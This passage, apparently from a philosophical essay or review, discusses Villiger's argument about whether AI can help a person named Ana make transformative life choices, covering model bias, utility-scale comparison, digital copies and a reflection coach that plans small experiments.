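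His argument assumes an unbiased AI, and that assumption matters most in hard choices. When Ana's own values don't decide between the options, even a slight bias towards growth in the model's reasons could decide for her. As in an interview, the system should ask for her reasons before it offers any.

In a transformative choice, which caring for a dying parent may be, Ana can't know what an option would be worth to her until she has lived it. Villiger argues that this creates a dilemma for AI, which can use either what the experience was worth to people like her, which reflects their values, or her own past choices and writing, which don't concern this experience. Everyone's utility scale also has an arbitrary zero and unit, so someone else's rating of 0.8 can't be converted to Ana's scale unless at least two outcomes have known positions on both. Verbal ratings such as "liked" or "disliked"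 are easier to collect but less exact, because people use the words differently.

He also considers a digital copy of the person that has "lived through" the choice and can report back. He thinks accurate copies are far off. Even with one, Ana would be talking to something that imitates the experience, and he doubts this would help her more than talking to someone who resembled her and has actually had it.

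Villiger concludes that if a person's values don't settle a choice without AI, they don't settle it with AI either. This seems too strong for decisions that are only partly new, because people can reason from similar experiences, as Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argued. Ana could also learn more before she commits. The reflection coach in *Design Sketches* would plan small experiments with the person and check in afterwards. Ana, for example, could work from a rented room in the new city for a month.
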